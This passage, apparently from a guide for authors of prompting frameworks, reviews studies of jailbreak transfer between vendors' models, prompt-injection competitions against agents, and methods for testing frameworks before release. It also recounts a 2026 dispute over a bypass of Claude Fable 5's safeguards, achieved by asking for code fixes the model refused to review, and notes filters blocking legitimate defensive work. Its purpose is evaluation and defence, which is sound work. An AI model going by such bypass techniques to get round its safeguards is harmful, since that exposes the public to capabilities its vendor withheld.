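|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Different data and separate runs | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. A new pretraining run changed the results far more than new data did. Among pairs of models from separate runs on the same data, only 27% shared the same most effective jailbreak template out of 91. Even repeating a run with the same random numbers gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in the chips' calculations build up during training.

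The strongest prompts still carried over well. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke each model most often and found that they broke models trained on different data about 92% as often. This fits Angell's conclusion that strength matters. It also means someone can know that a strong prompt will probably work on other models without knowing which of several prompts will work best.

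All the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they shared the same design and much the same safety training, so models from rival vendors probably differ more from each other. The study also counted any coherent answer other than a refusal as a failure of the safeguards, even if it contained no information useful for causing harm. The average failure rate was 52.8% according to the study's automatic judge, but fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels.

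When a vendor pretrains a new version of a model from scratch, a framework author's old test results may no longer hold, even if the data and safety training have hardly changed. A product that another company builds on the original pretrained model may behave much more like the model the author tested.

### Transfer between vendors

In *JailBound* (November 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues optimised jailbreaks on one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, and tried them unchanged on other models. They published transfer rates for several vendors.

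| Vendor | Target model | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 7B | 41.9% |
| Google | Gemma 3 9B | 43.9% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B | 44.4% |
| 01.AI | Yi 6B | 56.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 9B | 60.6% |

Across all the closed models Wu and colleagues tested, the rates were 17.5% to 24.2% for Anthropic, 29.5% to 36.3% for OpenAI and 36.2% to 47.5% for Google's Gemini. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the vendors' current products. The researchers did not determine why the rates differ, but filters, safety training and model size could all contribute.

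Neither of Angell's predictors fully fits the figures. Qwen2.5 7B is in the same family as the source model, yet jailbreaks transferred to it less often than to Yi 6B. The researchers also used two search methods, and attacks from the method that was generally weaker on the source model transferred better to every target. A prompt's strength on one model is therefore a useful sign of whether it will transfer, but a less reliable one when comparing prompts found by different methods.

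Attacks also transfer better from well-protected models to weaker ones than the reverse. Ball and colleagues found this with suffixes, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same pattern from a public competition in which entrants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Claude Opus 4.5. A likely reason is that only an unusually strong attack beats a well-protected model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, also reports high transfer between vendors' models and warns that they could fail together.

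Other tests of agents have found much less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) tried 2,809 attacks on 14 models acting as payment agents under instructions of varying strictness. Only 83 attacks obtained a forbidden payment from any model. Of those, 43 worked on just one model and none worked on more than five. But when the agent's own prompt told it to comply, 386 of 853 multi-message attacks worked on at least one model, and 13 of them worked on 13 of the 14. *APort Vault* attributes this to the instruction, not to the quality of the attacks. An agent's instruction file is the same kind of text as that prompt, so a published file with a broad order to comply could plausibly weaken many vendors' agents at once.

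### What an author can predict

Most authors cannot inspect a closed model's representations, but they can compare models' answers. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this for 82 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They converted each model's answers into numbers and placed models that answered alike close together. A model's position helped predict how often jailbreaks would succeed on it. Answers to harmless prompts were about as informative as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts.

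The researchers combined each model's position with its results on 50 test prompts, about 98% fewer than the full test, to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. This method scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Five test prompts were enough for it to beat the assumption that a model resembles others from the same provider.

Such methods can help an author choose which models to test. If a framework gets past one model's safeguards, then models that answer similarly and have equally weak or weaker safeguards are at risk, and so are products built on the same pretrained model. A framework that gets past the safeguards of a well-protected model probably affects many others, but a good result on that model doesn't predict good results on others. Helm's method estimates how often jailbreaks in general succeed on a model. The only way to find out what a particular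 framework will do is to run it on that model.

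## Testing a framework on several vendors' models before release

Before publishing a framework, its author can test it on a small panel of models. The author sends each model the same requests with and without the framework, and compares how many harmful ones the model answers in each case.

Unless an author also tests each model without the framework, they could blame the framework for answers the model would have given anyway. Timm and colleagues used no jailbreak when they sent four vendors' leading models 180 technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks, trying each request ten times. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests at least once, while each of the other three models answered one or none.

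### Ordinary frameworks with uneven effects

SEED 4.1 is a short framework meant to make models safer by changing how they reason about their goals. Its developer tested it on one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, with 400 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The share of harmful answers reportedly fell from just over half to under 2%. Even if that figure is right, it gives no evidence about other models. The test also included no harmless requests, so it could not show whether the framework made Mistral refuse those too, and a framework that made it refuse everything would have scored even better.

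Many frameworks contain worked examples, which can also affect safety. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) began conversations with examples of a model complying with harmless and harmful requests, then asked a new harmful question. With the number of harmful examples fixed, adding harmless ones made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply. It had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and made GPT-OSS 20B slightly more likely to comply.

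Dai and Patel fitted an equation in which *N* harmless examples change the log-odds of compliance by β × log(*N* + 1). They estimated β at −0.20 for Gemma and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. If the logarithm is natural, 32 harmless examples would roughly halve Gemma's odds of complying and raise GPT-OSS's by about 12%. Every context used for these estimates also contained at least eight harmful examples, so the estimates don't directly predict the effect of a framework with only harmless examples.

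Later examples also had more influence than earlier ones, so an author who rearranges them should test again. Harmless examples made a version of OLMo from earlier in training, unlike the finished model, comply more with harmful requests. This effect disappeared once the developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

Role templates can make a model follow more harmful requests and also refuse more harmless ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. They found both effects at the start of a conversation, compared with the same models playing no character.

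Over more than 100 exchanges, the models gradually dropped the character and refused harmful requests more often, approaching their refusal rate without it. When the user kept interviewing the character, the models also refused more harmless requests. A test of only the first answer would have missed these changes. The results are averages over models and characters, some of them villains, and may not apply to a template for a patient maths tutor.

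### How far vendors' safeguards differ

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues built in the summer of 2026, measures the differences between vendors in unusual detail. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself and 21 add something to it, such as a persona. Another 17 change its form, for instance by encoding the text, and six are follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

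The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations, and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester, on the flagship models of four vendors. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for dangerous information, and the rest stated a harmful purpose more openly.

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% (54) of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If at least four succeeded, they tried it on 24 others, and they ran the full set only if at least half of those succeeded.

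| Vendor | Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok cost $24. In the paper, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, but the announcement describes it as the price of an attack that works in every domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on either Grok or Gemini.

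The dollar figures for the weak and strong models also come from different calculations. For Grok and Gemini, the researchers divided their spending by the number of jailbreaks they found. They couldn't do this for Claude and GPT, so they estimated the minimum cost to an attacker who tries combinations one by one and stops at the first success. The second method gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The minimum of about $14,200 for Claude and GPT is 24 to 139 times as high. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

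Finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it may appear. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* still consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level is given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

or roughly *p* = 3/*n*. For 1,000 random combinations, *p* is about 0.3%. If the sample represents the whole pool of more than 100 million, some 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain in it. The true number may also be zero.

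A jailbreak that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted as universal. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, although these can be especially effective against well-protected models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the security company Gray Swan records its own tests, includes attacks spread over several messages and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

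The two models that resisted every FAR.AI combination relied on different safeguards. Even with no jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all 360 requests before Claude Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's service blocked most of the biological and cyber requests but far fewer of the others, which GPT-5.6 Sol itself usually refused. An author who tested a framework on Claude Fable 5 with the same requests might therefore learn very little about the framework, because the results would mostly reflect Anthropic's filter.

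### Choosing a panel

A useful panel has at least four models, including a strongly protected closed model and a less protected one. If a framework fails on the strongly protected model, it may also fail on many others. The panel also needs the less protected model, because a good result on the strongest one is little evidence that the framework is safe there.

The panel also needs an open-weight model, which the author should run without added filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which compares 56 models, tests closed models through their vendors' own services and runs open-weight models locally without filters, because a motivated attacker could run them that way. If many readers will use the open-weight model through a hosting company, the author can test that service separately.

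Finally, the author should include an older version that people still use, because a new release may be safer in one respect but not in others. When Timm and colleagues also tested their chosen combinations on Grok 4.3, ten were universal jailbreaks for biological requests, compared with none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

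These four are a minimum. An author who knows that most readers use a particular model, such as the one built into a popular coding tool, should add it to the panel even if its safeguards resemble those of a model already included.

### Requests with and without the framework

The author needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones on similar subjects. Artificial Analysis scores models on both, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The harmless set shows whether a framework that appears to make a model safer helps it recognise harm or only makes it refuse more often in general. It also shows whether the framework still serves its intended purpose.

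An existing test set such as ClearHarm, whose 179 requests Barton-Cooper used, saves the author from writing dangerous requests and lets other people compare results. Such sets test for deliberate misuse, so to look for accidental harm, the author also has to write requests that an ordinary reader might make while using the framework. Counting refusals isn't enough, because if a user describes an emergency to a model playing a doctor, the right answer may be to leave the role and tell the user to call an ambulance.

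Tests should place the framework where readers will use it, whether that is the system prompt or a user message. Timm and colleagues note that models treat a system prompt as more trustworthy than a user's message, so the same role template could have a stronger effect in the system prompt. An author who expects readers to use both positions should test both. Everything else, including the wording of the requests, should stay the same across tests.

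Instruction files for agents need a different test, because the danger may lie in what the agent does. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only written answers from models without tools. Someone writing an AGENTS.md file can give each agent a disposable copy of a project and some routine tasks, then check whether the file makes the agent more likely to delete data, change settings or send information elsewhere without asking.

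### Reasoning settings and long conversations

Many models can answer with more or less reasoning, and the product a reader uses may set the amount. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, but Barton-Cooper's results for Gemini 2.5 were an exception. The author should therefore test the framework at the highest and lowest reasoning settings available.

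In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) measured the effects of reasoning and conversation length. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also ran 6,986 attacks within conversations, where the attacker could change approach after each reply. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% in conversations.

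| Vendor | Model | Success rate for single prompts | Success rate in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning look equally vulnerable to single-prompt attacks, but in conversations one was the most resistant of the 15 models and the other the least. Testing a vendor's cheaper model was also not a reliable substitute for testing its flagship. Attacks in conversations succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 Mini, about half the rate on GPT-5.4.

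Conley and Chang compared five types of conversation attack. Across all the models, success rates ranged from 20.0% to 29.9%, with role-play the highest. This is a reason to test role templates in conversations, although the attackers chose their roles to get harmful answers.

The single prompts and the conversations covered different subjects, so the gap between the two columns doesn't reflect conversation length alone. Cisco's staff also selected many prompts because they were effective, so the rates don't describe everyday use. In Cisco's report, the range of 8% to 88% covers many subjects, including bomb threats and attempts to reveal a hidden system prompt, but The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* links it to questions about biological weapons.

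An earlier Cisco study found a similar weakness in eight open-weight models. According to the news site DIGIT, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks, reaching a 92.78% success rate on Mistral Large 2.

Conversations made the models in Cisco's tests more vulnerable on average, while the personas that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied became safer as conversations went on. The content of the earlier messages probably explains the difference. Cisco's simulated attackers used them to press for a harmful answer, whereas the persona conversations consisted of interviews and ordinary tasks. An author should test a framework with both a long, innocent conversation that ends in a harmful request and a shorter one in which the user persists after a refusal.

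Testing a framework in long conversations doesn't require a new conversation for every question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten different points and asked every test question at each point. An author could use three points, such as the first message, the tenth and the fiftieth. The comparison without the framework needs its own conversation, because earlier answers written in character would carry over the framework's influence.

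### Checking the automatic judge

A test of this size produces thousands of answers, so most researchers have another model judge them. Timm and colleagues required an answer to pass three checks: whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

Five members of their team then labelled 600 answers by hand, and 84 of their labels differed from the judge's. Reviewers checked those 84 again without seeing the earlier verdicts and overturned 18 of the human labels, which brought agreement with the judge to 89%. Human labels also contain mistakes, so at least some answers should have two independent readers.

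The judge missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11% of those in cyber. An overall accuracy figure could therefore hide a serious weakness in the subject that matters most for a particular framework.

An individual author can run a smaller check. One member of Luz de Araujo's team rated 250 answers and conversation messages. Agreement with the judge was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For every model, the framework's author should take separate random samples of the answers the judge passed and those it failed, and read them without knowing which were produced with the framework.

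The author should also calculate the judge's error rates separately for answers written with and without the framework. A role template changes the style of an answer, and a judge that fails to flag dangerous advice written in a pirate's voice could make the template look safe.

### Reading the results of a small test

In the following example, all the figures are invented. An author runs ClearHarm's 179 requests on two models.

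| Invented model | Harmful answers without the framework | Harmful answers with the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 179 (1.1%) | 2 of 179 (1.1%) |
| Model B | 9 of 179 (5.0%) | 61 of 179 (34.1%) |

An author who tested only Model A would miss the problem on Model B, where harmful answers rise by 29 percentage points. If the two runs are independent samples, the increase has a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 37 points and is far too large to be due to chance.

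The judge's mistakes affect the size of the increase. If a judge misses a share *m* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true rate is

(observed rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

If the judge had the same error rates as FAR.AI's, 23.6% and 2.3%, Model B's true rates would be about 4% without the framework and 43% with it. Both of Model A's apparent successes could be false alarms. The author can check by reading them.

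The framework may still have an effect on Model A. Two harmful answers in 179 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, so the framework could have doubled a rate of 1% without the test showing it. By the formula used above for FAR.AI's combinations, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.7% after no harmful answers in 179 and about 9.5% after none in 30. A model that answers 5% of harmful requests would answer none of 30 about one time in five.

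An author needs 299 requests without a harmful answer to bring the upper limit below 1%. A small test can therefore reveal a large problem such as Model B's, but it can't show that a framework is safe. These limits also account only for chance and apply only to requests like those in the test. A framework might have a quite different effect on other subjects.

Testing many combinations makes false positives likely. Six models, two reasoning settings and three conversation lengths give 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of them would show a significant change even if the framework did nothing. The author should retest any surprising result with new requests before relying on it.

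### Recording versions and dates

Test results go out of date quickly. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 entered the company's security ranking in last place in August 2026. The newer Grok 4.7 is third in a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. A warning that a framework is unsafe "on Grok" would be too vague to show which of these models to avoid.

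For each run, the author should record the model's full version name, the date, the reasoning setting and the service or computer that ran the model. The record should also include the exact text of the framework, its position in the conversation, the requests, the number of attempts and the judge. With these details, someone else can repeat the test when a vendor releases a new model, or tell whether a changed result comes from the model or from an edit to the framework.

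Testing can leave the author with a collection of dangerous answers. The author can record the counts and settings in an ordinary project file, but should keep the answers in encrypted storage and delete those no longer needed as evidence.

### Testing with little money

With 179 harmful and 179 harmless requests, the 36 comparisons above would take 25,776 answers. To reduce the number, the author can test in stages, as FAR.AI did, starting with 40 requests in each comparison, which takes 2,880 answers, and running the full set only where the framework seems to make a difference. This would catch an effect as large as Model B's but could miss a smaller one, so at least one weaker model should get the full test whatever the first stage shows.

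Published results for similar models can fill some of the gaps. Helm and colleagues' method combines them with a few direct tests. With one test prompt, the method gave the direct result 11% of the weight on average and the similar models' results the rest. With 50 test prompts, it gave the direct results 73%.

Helm's team also applied the method to 100 system prompts on one small Gemma model, treating each prompt as a separate system. A prompting framework often serves as a system prompt, so its author might be able to use the same method to find which of several drafts needs the most testing. The author would still need results for enough other systems to compare the drafts with, and the prediction would be about jailbreaks in general, as it was for models.

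The same study gives some guidance on how small a panel can be. The researchers looked for a short example of a refusal that would reduce jailbreaks when placed before a request. They chose the best example for each of a few representative models, then gave every other model the example from the representative it most resembled. Three representatives were enough for most of the benefit. Matching models by the similarity of their answers worked only about 2% better than matching them by vendor, so an author without the tools to compare answers would lose little by choosing models from different vendors.

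That experiment measured how well a defence transfers, and harmful effects may follow a different pattern. The experiment still suggests that when a test goes badly, an author can try adding an example of an appropriate refusal to the framework. Because Dai and Patel found that the same kind of example can affect models differently, the author would then have to retest the revised framework on the whole panel.

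### Accounts and terms of use

Sending a model hundreds of dangerous requests looks much like the misuse that vendors try to detect, and it may breach their terms of use even if the tester wants to prevent harm. The Next Web reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in 2025. Having a good reason for asking does not always prevent a request from being blocked. The same article says Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

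Before starting, an author should read the terms of every vendor whose models will be tested and of any company that resells access. If the terms forbid attempts to get past safeguards, the author needs written permission. A separate test account may limit the disruption if the vendor closes it, but it doesn't make a forbidden test acceptable.

Running open-weight models locally avoids the risk to the author's accounts, although the models' licences and the law still apply. Timm and colleagues relied on open-weight models to prepare their test because closed models often refused even to rate whether a request was suitable. An author without a vendor's permission can test the most dangerous subjects on open-weight models and send only harmless requests to hosted ones. However, the author won't know how the framework affects the hosted models' safeguards until the vendor, or a tester with the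 vendor's permission, runs the harmful requests.

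## Estimating the harm that publication adds

Panel tests measure how often a framework leads each model to give harmful answers. The harm from publishing it also depends on which models readers use, what they ask, and what they could already do without it. Accidental harm adds up across all the models readers use, while harm from deliberate misuse depends on the option that works best for the attacker.

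### Accidental harm on each model

When readers use a framework in good faith, the expected harm from publication is

*n*₁*d*₁*L*₁ + *n*₂*d*₂*L*₂ + *n*₃*d*₃*L*₃ + …,

with one term for each model. Here *n* is the number of readers who use the framework with that model, *d* is the rise in the share of them who come to harm, and *L* is the average loss per case. The formula uses the rise because some readers would have come to harm on the same model without the framework.

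Suppose that 10,000 people use a role template for medical questions, and that they use three models between them. All the figures are invented.

| Invented model | Readers | Rise in harm rate | Expected extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7,000 | None | 0 |
| Model B | 2,500 | 0.1 percentage points | 2.5 |
| Model C | 500 | 2 percentage points | 10 |
| All models | 10,000 | 0.125 percentage points | 12.5 |

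Model C's vendor has 5% of the readers but accounts for 80% of the expected cases, so an author who tested only the two popular models would find a fifth of them. Averaging the three models' rises without weighting them by readership would overestimate the harm, giving a rise of 0.7 percentage points, or 70 cases.

The loss per case can also differ between models. An agent with access to a company's only database can do more damage than a chatbot without tools, even if both fail equally often.

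A panel test measures *d* only indirectly, because it gives the share of risky questions that receive a harmful answer, and most readers may never ask a risky question. If one reader in ten asks one and acts on the reply, Model C's rise of 2 points among readers would appear as a rise of 20 points in the test. Model B's would appear as a rise of 1 point, which a test with 179 questions would probably miss.

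If Model A gave no harmful answers to 179 risky questions, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.7%. At that rate, 700 readers asking it such questions would get about 12 harmful answers, nearly as many as on the other two models combined. To lower that upper limit to one, the author would need about 2,100 questions with no harmful answers. A small test is enough to find Model C's problem, but the most popular model needs a large test even if it seems safe.

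A framework can also make some models safer. If the template reduced harm on Model A by 0.2 points, it would prevent 14 cases there, and the total for all three models would fall to −1.5. But the ten people harmed on Model C would be no better off, and Model C's vendor would still have a flaw to fix, so an author should keep the figure for each model as well as the total.

The number of readers on each model is usually a guess, because a download count doesn't record which model people use and leaves out copies in other repositories. The author can repeat the calculation with several plausible splits of readers across models. In the example, moving another 500 readers from Model A to Model C would nearly double the total, to 22.5 cases.

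### Deliberate misuse and the attacker's other options

An attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from a new framework. If *v* is the value to the attacker of the best model that the framework opens, and *u* is the value of the best option already available, publication adds

max(0, *v* − *u*).

Suppose a framework opens a model whose help with some task is worth 70 to an attacker, on an invented scale from 0 to 100. The framework adds 10 if a free model already gives help worth 60, and nothing if the free model's help is worth 75. Opening two more models worth 50 and 30 doesn't change either result, although both would count towards accidental harm if ordinary readers used them.

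The value of *u* differs between attackers. Someone who can run an automated search for jailbreaks, as Timm and colleagues did, may already have help worth 75. A beginner who can only copy and paste may have help worth 20. The same published framework adds nothing for the first person and up to 50 for the second. The beginner might gain less than that, because someone who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one gets less value from the same model. Still, publishing a framework may be harmful even if a security expert tries it and learns nothing.

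The alternatives also change over time. If the vendor of the free model worth 75 fixes its safeguards, and the next best model is worth 60, a framework that added nothing on the day of publication starts to add 10. By then the author can't withdraw it. Open-weight models last longer as alternatives than hosted ones, because people can keep using downloaded copies.

Authors would need to know the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they would cause to turn these values into an amount of harm. Most have no reliable figures for any of these. The formula is still useful for comparing two versions of a framework, or for checking the argument that publishing a framework adds no harm because attackers have other options.

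### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied groups whose safety depends on one member. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island on which each landowner builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so raising any other section doesn't help. He called such protection a weakest-link good. A best-shot good depends on the largest single contribution. For example, when several missile batteries defend a city, one hit is enough to destroy an incoming missile.

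In 2004 Hal Varian applied the weakest-link and best-shot ideas to the reliability of computer systems. When people choose their own level of effort, the reliability of a weakest-link system is limited by the member who has the least to gain relative to the effort required. In a best-shot system, one member may do all the work while the others benefit.

Many people describe AI vendors as a weakest-link group. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." This is nearly true when several models can do what an attacker wants and the attacker doesn't care which one to use. If one vendor then strengthens its safeguards, the attacker switches to a competitor's model, and total harm hardly changes.

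The description doesn't apply to accidental harm, because ordinary readers don't look for the least protected model. Every vendor that improves its safeguards protects its own users, whatever its competitors do.

Even when an unguarded model is available, publishing a framework can add to the harm from deliberate misuse if that model is not very capable. Suppose the unguarded model gives a misuser 30 units of help, and a far more capable model would give 90 if its safeguards failed. A framework that bypasses those safeguards adds 60 units. The capable model's safeguards therefore still matter a great deal, and its vendor can't use the weaker model's availability to justify relaxing them.

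Some attackers can't choose which model to target. Someone who wants to steal data from a particular company has to deceive the agent that company uses. A badly protected agent at another firm doesn't help them, so each vendor's safeguards protect its own customers.

Defence is sometimes a best-shot good. If one researcher finds a flaw in free software and its developers repair it, every user can install the repair. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relied partly on this idea. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first gave its Mythos model to 12 technology and financial firms so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. However, repairs protect only the users who install them.

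### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how much a bypass of one model's safeguards added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only selected organisations received Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was available to the public with much stronger safeguards. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given the public capabilities close to those of Mythos 5.

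Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon reported a bypass. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but produced repairs when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

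Programmers ask models to fix code every day, and a published debugging framework would naturally include that request. The same request can also help an attacker. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so someone could use the repairs to locate weaknesses in other people's software.

The finding reached the government within days. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the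 agency believed it was possible to remove Fable 5's safeguards.

On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

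The government argued that the bypass removed the barrier between a consumer product and a dangerous tool. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

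In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the government was treating a narrow bypass as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It suspected that no vendor could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

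Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic names produced the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For these tasks, *v* was no higher than *u*, so the bypass added nothing.

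About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take them away from defenders. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report on the finding, and that her colleagues had signed the letter without seeing it.

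Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show that the same technique would fail to find harder ones. The best argument for the government's position comes from a critic of the order, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that if a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the worrying part is that it got out.

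Mowshowitz doubted that the reported bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities in Fable 5, and proposed a test. Testers would choose real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One person would attack it using Fable 5 and the bypass, without knowing where the flaw was, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the first person did better, the bypass would have added something. This test would estimate max(0, *v* − *u*), because it measures both values on the same task and uses a task difficult enough for them to differ.

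Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline when officials asked, however weak their reasons, and argued with them afterwards. His reason was political, since he did not think the bypass was dangerous.

The government's decision is a poor guide to how severe the bypass was, because officials had other reasons for distrust. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, describe an earlier disagreement over organisations that Anthropic had added to the list for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

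The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter for the reported technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

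The new filter nearly always blocks the technique, but its benefit is uncertain. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the filter does little to hinder an attacker whose target has flaws that are easy to find. The filter would matter more if the technique could have been used to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which is the possibility that worried the government.

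The new filter also blocks more requests from harmless users. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber gives a small example in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Its author asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, and the filter interrupted and switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

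Anthropic was still trying to reduce such errors in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the filters on its general models block most cybersecurity work, and offers looser filters to vetted professionals. Many defenders can therefore avoid the stricter restrictions, but only if they apply and qualify. An estimate of the harm from a published bypass should include the defensive work that filters block in response, because a vendor's response can affect far more people than the bypass itself.

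### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

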